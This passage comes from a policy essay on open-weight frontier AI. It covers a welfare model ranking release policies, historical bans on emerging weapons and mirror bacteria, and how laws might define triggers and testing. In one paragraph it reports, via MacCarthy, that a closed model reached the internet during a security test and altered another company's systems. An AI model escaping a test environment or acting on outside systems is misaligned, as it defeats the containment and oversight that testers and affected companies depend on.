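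Whether adversaries get access faster than defenders depends on the route they use. The measured lag in hacking is four to seven months, but when a rival publishes matching weights, defenders can download them on the same day as attackers. If everyone waited an average of 5.5 months for that, both groups would gain access at a rate of about 2.2 a year, and neither would get it sooner. Adversaries get ahead through theft, illegal resellers and distillation, which most defenders cannot or will not use. In Commey's model, the two groups' waits are independent, so it cannot represent a single release that ends both.

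### Which policy comes out best

To rank the policies, Commey adds up the benefits of each, subtracts the harm, and then subtracts a one-time loss *I* for the fact that nobody can recall published weights:

welfare = discounted total of (benefit − harm) − *I*.

In the model, harm grows disproportionately as the gap between adversaries' abilities and those of defenders widens, and misuse by opportunistic attackers adds to it. Wider access helps defence because many independent maintainers know software that no central team would examine. Safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse at the baseline, but they also make defenders 13% less effective.

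The table gives the baseline result, then the share of cases each policy wins when thirteen of the inputs vary. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of these inputs within a main set of ranges, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share won, main ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
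| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Only the differences between the welfare figures matter, and the first two policies are nearly tied. At the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed, so it is not a recommendation.

The shares depend heavily on the assumed ranges, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access comes out ahead in 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. Within the main ranges, it comes out ahead in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The assumed benefits of openness matter about as much, with controlled access ahead in 31.5% of cases where they are smallest and 6.5% where they are largest. The speed of adversaries matters less, with controlled access's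 share falling from 25.3% to 12.9% as they get faster.

So a government can use the model to see what the choice of policy depends on, but not to make that choice. The one-time loss, which Commey sets at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, is especially important for dangerous technologies. At the baseline, raising it to about 0.73 would put controlled access ahead of safeguarded release. The widest range stops at 0.90, but an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic might warrant a much higher figure, and the shares in the table don't cover such a case.

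The case is simpler when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding does not change that state's abilities. Withholding is then justified only if preventing opportunistic misuse and lasting losses outweighs what defenders and other users would have gained. A country that bans open release on its own is often in this position.

### How much of a head start defenders get

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders do this, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

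*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders win the race if it never ends. The second reduces this because the window closes.

Commey's baseline μ of 2.5 means defenders take just under five months on average. With an adversary rate of 0.95 and a one-year window, the chance of success is about 0.70. Keeping the window open forever would raise it only to 0.72, while halving the time defenders need would raise it to 0.84. After the first few months, then, a government gains more by speeding up defenders than by extending the window. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to speed defenders up by checking software flaws found with AI and passing them to those who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly fixes followed.

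If adversaries need only 5.5 months on average, even an unlimited window gives defenders about a 53% chance of finishing in time. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. At the baseline rates, a window that short gives defenders about a 9% chance. A few well-prepared teams could fix urgent flaws in two weeks, but most organisations could not.

The formula gives even worse odds for biology. If a defence takes two years on average, as a vaccine might, an unlimited window succeeds only about 34% of the time against adversaries at the baseline rate. The formula also covers only a single typical defender and leaves out leaks. Admitting more defenders protects more people but makes a leak more likely. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to results, such as tested fixes and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date alone.

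### What a development ban would change

Commey's model starts with a finished AI model, so it can be used to rank policies for releasing one but not to assess a ban on developing it. Under a development ban, adversaries would have no model to steal or distil, and would have to develop one themselves or get it from someone who had broken the ban.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.60 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 comes from copying the laboratory's model and 0.35 from independent work. If the ban stopped all the copying but didn't affect the independent work, their average wait would rise from about one year to almost three. The ban would delay them less if most of the rate came from foreign laboratories that ignored it.

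A ban on development would also sacrifice more benefits than a ban on release, because nobody could use even a hosted version. If the ban covered AI that finds software flaws, defenders would lose a tool that could help them from the day it was finished, and they would have nothing comparable if a hostile state built one anyway. They would lose less from a ban on AI that helps people make pathogens, since a vaccine would take years even with the model. But a general-purpose model may have both abilities, so banning it because it could help make pathogens would also deprive defenders of its help in finding software flaws.

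## Earlier bans on weapons and research that did not yet exist

Since 1899, governments have signed several treaties against weapons that were still crude or did not yet exist, and scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back work that worried them. For each case, someone designing a new ban needs to know how developed the technology was, who wanted it, what the ban covered, whether others could detect a breach, and whether the ban held.

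| Ban | State of the technology | Who wanted it | What the ban covered | Could others see a breach? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | No army had them | Few, until 1915 | Use in war | Yes | No |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Crude | Armies, once aircraft improved | Use in war, for five years | Yes | It lapsed, and several powers refused to renew it |
| Nuclear fission results, 1939–40 | Chain reaction unproved | Physicists, then governments | Publication | Yes | Not in 1939, mostly from 1940 |
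| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Bombs and rockets ready | Hardly anyone | Placing them in space | Partly | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Already in arsenals | The Soviet Union and a few others | Making and keeping them | Rarely | No |
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | First experiments done | Many biologists | Doing the experiments, for some months | Partly | Yes |
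| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Cloud seeding of doubtful effect | Few | Large-scale hostile use | Partly | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, one on sale | Some armies | Use and transfer | Usually | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Some components | Almost nobody now | US federal funding | Partly | So far |

### Three treaties that mostly held

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit or anywhere else in space. Nobody had done so, but both superpowers already had the technology. The United States had set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, and both countries could launch heavy satellites. Neither gave up much by agreeing to the ban, because a warhead in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is expensive to maintain, while a missile in a silo is always ready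 and takes about half an hour to reach another continent.

The Soviet Union kept the one version it valued, testing a missile that put its warhead into a low orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in November 1967 that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The system stayed in service until 1983. Nobody inspects satellites before launch, so the ban depends partly on trust. In February 2024 US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would breach the treaty if Russia put it in orbit.

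The 1977 convention on environmental modification followed a military programme. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to turn North Vietnam's supply route to mud. Nobody could show how much extra rain fell. The convention forbids hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Its negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" about a season. They also had in mind artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody knew how to make. Research, peaceful weather modification and hostile use on a smaller scale remain legal.

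Blinding lasers were much closer to the battlefield. By 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyes from kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights that could also blind the person behind them. The Pentagon cancelled its weapon in October 1995, the same month that states adopted the protocol. The cancellation was a real but small sacrifice. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover rangefinders, target designators or lasers that dazzle temporarily, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

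Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon early. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that it is a poor precedent. Armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does, and the protocol still allowed almost all military lasers. Autonomous weapons are far more varied, some were already in use, and they may give armies abilities they can't get any other way. Sean Watts, another legal scholar, argued the same year that whether states accept limits on a weapon depends partly on how effective it is and whether armies have already deployed it. The same objections apply to a ban on frontier AI models, which have even more uses.

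All three treaties also restrict what states do with a weapon but not research into it. A state may lawfully develop and store a blinding laser, so the treaties are weak evidence about development bans.

### The Hague declarations

In 1899 delegates at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such a shell. Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer and delegate, refused to support the ban for that reason. Nobody could yet say whether gas would be decisive or crueller than existing weapons. He also saw no logic in objecting to gas when navies could lawfully drown hundreds of men by sinking a ship at night. The United States did not sign.

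At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders argued that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, but both sides soon fired enormous numbers of gas shells, which it did cover. Gas had seemed of little use in 1899, but by 1915 the armies on the Western Front wanted anything that might break the deadlock.

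A second declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. William Crozier, another American delegate, had argued for the time limit. Bombs dropped from the balloons of the day could not be aimed and would kill at random, but he thought a later aircraft might strike precisely and shorten a war. When the declaration came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy did not join. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya.

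An expiry date on a ban has some merit when nobody understands the technology, because it forces governments to reconsider the ban once they know more, but by then some of them also know how useful the weapon is.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention avoids the loophole in the gas declaration because it defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing specific agents. States may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The ban therefore covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972, whether natural or laboratory-made.

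The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in the table that forbids making the weapon. Biological weapons already existed when it was written. The United States had made them for more than 25 years before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, when American officials thought the weapons unreliable and already had nuclear ones. But the convention's wording also banned future agents before anyone had invented them.

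The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Biopreparat, founded soon after the signing, posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. South Africa also had a secret programme in the 1980s, as some of the scientists who warned about mirror life note in Think Global Health.

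A ban that depends on purpose is hard to enforce because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001. A working group on strengthening the convention was still meeting in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

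### Restraint by scientists

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split, and several groups were trying to find out whether it releases enough neutrons to split others and sustain a chain reaction. In February Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris suggesting that they not publish such results. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in the United States to delay their papers. Joliot's group reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April that it releases about 3.5 per nucleus. That estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look possible. The physicists in the United States then published as well. Within days of Joliot's April paper, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

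The plan needed every capable group to agree, so one refusal was enough to end it. Joliot had a discovery to claim credit for and good reason to doubt that everyone else would stay silent.

A second attempt went better: from 1940, American journals sent papers on fission to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication, and most did. The results kept secret included measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with their own graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

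In July 1974, soon after biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Seven months later, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the system of laboratory safety levels now used worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

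No one is known to have broken the pause. Biologists were asked to give up a few months of work, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. Over the following years the authorities relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short delay while people study a danger, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban. The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet programme was free to use the new methods.

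### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse everything at once, so such a bacterium will exist only if people build it.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Funders later treated building a mirror cell as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million for work to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

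In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build a mirror cell, published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life" (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They expected a mirror bacterium to escape many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, because these defences depend on molecules fitting together. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and it could still feed, since many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

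A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues thought the dependence would be fairly easy to engineer away once the bacterium existed. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The benefits of creating a mirror bacterium would be small, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living cell.

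They therefore recommended stopping all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and not producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They proposed no new limits on individual mirror molecules and thought most research on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue.

#### How far away it is, and how dangerous

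Laboratories have made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, but nobody has made a complete mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. An ordinary ribosome contains more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA. Nobody has built even a normal living cell entirely from non-living parts. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

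That forecast leaves plenty of time to legislate. If the earliest date is the end of 2034, a legislature that took 51 months, as the European Union did with its AI Act, could start in September 2030 and finish in time. It would have to start earlier if the ban also covered intermediate steps, such as the ribosome, or if AI sped up the biological research.

Some scientists question the warning. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes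 mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Zhu and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research.

The critics have a stronger case about immunity than about drugs. Ireland reports simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work, and describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO accepts that chemists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines, but considers it probably impossible to protect all the affected species. Perrin's point about antibiotics does not address this problem, because wild plants cannot be treated with them.

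Researchers can settle some of the dispute without building anything dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules. With most other bans that precede an invention, researchers would have to wait for the invention to get more evidence.

#### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate separates useful mirror molecules from dangerous mirror organisms. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, called for a clear distinction between the two so that regulation would not stifle useful work. The hard cases fall in between, such as a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins for drugs cheaply but would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should make one.

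Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". A rule against only the finished bacterium would let someone lawfully do everything except the last step, but a rule against the mirror ribosome would deprive drug researchers of a tool that is harmless by itself. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce, because publishing the method would let anyone else take the next step.

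#### What scientists, funders and governments have decided

In February 2025, at a meeting to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. All work aimed at mirror bacteria has probably stopped, according to an essay in Think Global Health.

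Several funders in the United States confirmed that they would not pay for such work, Ireland reports, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not adopted one by February 2026.

Part of the reason is that experts were unsure. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a survey of people who might conduct or regulate the research. Of those surveyed, 27% supported prohibiting work explicitly aimed at mirror organisms now, 31% opposed it and 42% did not know. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. In March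 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, is the strongest decision. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report such work may lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report banned kinds of research funded by others, which makes some private work visible.

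The policy still falls well short of a ban on development. According to another footnote, stopping all American organisations would require a statute, so a company using its own money could lawfully try to build a mirror cell. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research as of September.

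The rest of the policy met much more resistance. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, would stay suspended. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The mirror-life footnote stopped no known project, so it had no grant holders to oppose it, which is the advantage of acting before a technology has owners and users.

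RAND researchers want governments to go further. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand. Scott Alexander's advice to wait for a small disaster would not work here, and his own test would allow early action in such a case. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to involve China from the start and to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. They warn that some scientists may still pursue it because they reject the risk or believe they can control it.

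### When early bans have held

Supporters of the bans that held mostly gave up little. Superpowers had better places than orbit for their warheads, and armies had other ways to disable soldiers than blinding them. But governments can misjudge what they are giving up. Gas looked almost as useless in 1899 as weather warfare did in 1977, and the 1899 ban failed when a war made gas valuable.

A ban also draws less opposition when it leaves related uses alone. The laser protocol allowed rangefinders, and the proposed limits on mirror life would allow mirror drugs. But a narrow ban can leave loopholes. The gas declaration named a means of delivery, so an army could claim to comply by using another. A ban that names the harmful result or purpose leaves fewer loopholes, but inspectors then have to find out what people intend.

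Detection deters a government from breaking a ban only if it fears the response more than it values the weapon. Everyone could see the gas at Ypres, for example, but that did not prevent its use. A ban on development still needs a way to detect violations, because the work happens indoors and a breach may remain secret for years. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has written widely on preventive arms control, recommends that governments assess a military technology before anyone deploys it, and design the means of verification along with the limits. The treaties of 1967, 1972 and 1977 were weak on verification.

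These cases cannot show how often early bans succeed. They are the famous ones, and bans that governments discussed and then dropped left fewer records. Some of the weapons might not have been built even without a treaty, since hardly anyone wanted them. Even if the treaties of 1967, 1977 and 1995 were a random sample, three successes out of three would be weak evidence. If only 37% of such bans succeeded, the same result would still occur about one time in twenty. A country may also be secretly violating a ban that appears to be holding. For a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak, Western experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

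Frontier AI meets few of the conditions. It already exists, millions of people use it, and companies and governments want it badly. A ban limited to dangerous biological abilities would deprive them of much less, so it would be more like the proposed ban on mirror bacteria. But a general-purpose AI model may learn useful and dangerous biology together, while a chemist can make a mirror protein without getting close to creating a mirror bacterium.

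## Writing the rule and choosing what triggers it

A ban has to describe the dangerous case in words that a court can apply. Its drafters must decide what to forbid, whether to stop release or development, what triggers the rule, who does the testing and when the rule expires. Lawmakers have tried several approaches since 2024, but most of their texts have gaps that a developer could exploit.

### What the rule forbids

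A ban can cover weights, training methods, research, or anything that gives people a certain capability.

Weights are the easiest to define. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. But a developer can give people a model without publishing its weights. In 2023 the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, because of Meta's licence. Anyone who had Llama could add the differences to its weights and get Vicuna.

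Training methods are harder to ban, because the same methods produce harmless models and a short paper can describe them. A ban on methods would cover much of ordinary computer science, though a narrow ban might be reasonable, such as one on a data set built to teach models how to work with dangerous viruses. A ban on research goes further, since it stops people from finding out how to make the technology. Such a ban suits mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone wants, much better than AI.

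A ban on a capability covers weights, differences between weights and any format that people invent later, much as the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972. The difficulty is measuring the capability. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident by giving help that "is not publicly available" with a biological weapon.

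That phrase could let a developer argue that, if an open-weight model already gives the same help, the help is publicly available and its own model adds no risk. Another clause excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that developers should not be able to use existing AI models as an excuse. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. A better text would expressly rule out this excuse, because small improvements from one model to the next add up.

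### Stopping release or development

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated both the training and the release of AI models. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. After training, the developer could not have published the model if that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. The bill didn't specify what test result would make a risk unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess what a court might decide.

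A law meant to stop the development of a model has to take effect before the laboratory finishes it. The trigger therefore has to be something an inspector can observe earlier, such as the computing power a company plans to use, its training data, or the score of a half-trained model or a predecessor. For example, once any model reached a set score in biology, the law could ban starting a training run more than three times as large as that model's. This would work only if ability grew gradually from one model to the next, and some models have made large jumps, at least in hacking.

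The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. These limits protect companies from an indefinite shutdown. They do little harm when the company hosts the model, because the government can act again if an order lapses too soon. But if an order against publishing weights lapses for even one day, the developer can publish them that day, and a new order can't reverse the release.

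### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Advantage | How it becomes outdated | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Known before training starts | Better methods need less computation | Distil a stronger model |
| Measured capability | Close to the actual danger | People find better ways to use old models | Test a weak or heavily safeguarded version |
| Named list | Everyone knows what it covers | New models appear | Rename or slightly alter the model |
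| Condition set in advance | No new law needed when danger appears | The test ages | Never take the test |

Training computation is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per token for each weight the model uses. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. V3 used about a third of that, although DeepSeek reported scores close to those of leading closed models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the European threshold but below the 10²⁶ in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act.

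As training methods improve, a fixed threshold covers less of what it was meant to cover. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would spare ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper, but the official could not lower it to catch a dangerous ability that had become easier to reach. The bill adds later fine-tuning to the computation of the original training run, so a company could not stay under the limit by splitting the training in two. It does not mention the computation used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer copies, so a developer could still use distillation to stay under the limit.

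Some bills also set financial thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A revenue threshold spares small companies, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from the model, so the bill could miss open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

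Size is also a poor guide to some dangers. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones SB 1047 covered. In 2024, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* gave the example of people making sexual images of children with open models far smaller than the US government's threshold for "dual-use" models, which was then 10 billion weights.

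A trigger based on measured capability avoids this problem. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it also prevents them from checking for themselves whether a model is covered, so the order lets them ask. The order sets no equivalent test for biology.

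A test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A model that passed in January may fail in June because someone has found a better way to prompt it or has connected it to new tools. If its weights are already public, the new result comes too late to prevent their release.

The order that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 listed the two models by name. This was quick and left no doubt about what was covered, but the order did not apply to the next model. Drug laws have the same weakness, because chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result until legislators add it to the list. Lists work better for things that change slowly, such as known dangerous viruses.

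A legislature that sets the triggering condition in advance can do the slow work of making the rule before the rule is needed. In 2024 NTIA considered restricting, monitoring or promoting open weights, and recommended monitoring. It argued that this would give the government time to build up staff and knowledge and let it target any later restrictions more precisely. That was reasonable when there was little evidence of danger. But NTIA did not specify a test result that would trigger restrictions, so a government that found a dangerous model would still have had to make a rule while open-weight developers caught up.

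These triggers work best together. Computation is easy to measure, so it can determine which models need testing, and the test results can then determine which ones a developer may publish.

### Exemptions for open models

Legislators have often treated open release as a reason for lighter rules. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's technical documentation requirements. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing such risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

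So the exemption mostly saves paperwork for developers of less capable models. The larger gap is that even the developer of a systemic-risk model can publish the weights without the Commission's approval. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would not affect copies already downloaded.

The US export rule of January 2025 controlled the export of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but excluded all published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them. The rule also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so its threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. The Commerce Department judged that, at the time, the benefits of published weights outweighed the risks. In May 2025, two days before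 companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced plans to withdraw it.

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the testing programme that followed the June 2026 order apparently leaves out open-weight models too. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new model from review just because anyone will be able to download it. He opposes banning open models as a category, but argues that a review is ineffective unless models that fail it become illegal.

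He is right about the exemption, because testing before release matters more for a model that its developer cannot withdraw.

### Who tests and who can stop a release

In late 2026, federal testing in the United States was still formally voluntary. Under the White House order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order specifies that the section on this access does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing AI models, so a president who wanted to forbid an open release would need a different legal basis.

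OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by CAISI in a blueprint published the same day. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish the tests on time. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", a term several of its provisions depend on.

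The law has to specify whether a developer may release a model when the tester is late. If release is allowed, a government can defeat its own law by underfunding the tester, but if the developer must wait, underfunding amounts to a ban on all releases. For open weights, waiting is the better default because release is permanent, but the law then needs a deadline and some remedy for the developer.

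Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation and for giving the government legal authority to block dangerous models. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A small company that distilled a strong model cheaply would be exempt, however capable its model was. The mandatory tests Anthropic called for in July would cover more models, because they would apply globally to every sufficiently capable one.

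The FRONTIER Act would rely on private testers that the government licenses. Only companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A tester that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. A company that had trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI would have to publish a report on the model's risks, which no outsider would have to check. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

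Senate negotiators were drafting something closer to a release ban. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published the bill's text. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

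### Expiry and review

A law that expires automatically forces legislators to reconsider it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Trahan's office. If such a law lapses by accident, states can regulate AI development again.

If a release ban lapses by accident, developers may publish every model they have held back before legislators can renew it. Release bans should therefore last until legislators repeal them, with regular reviews of the test and the threshold. Developers also need a way to reopen a decision about their own model, because a model that is too dangerous to release today may be acceptable once a vaccine exists or hospitals have replaced old software.

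### Tiered and staged release

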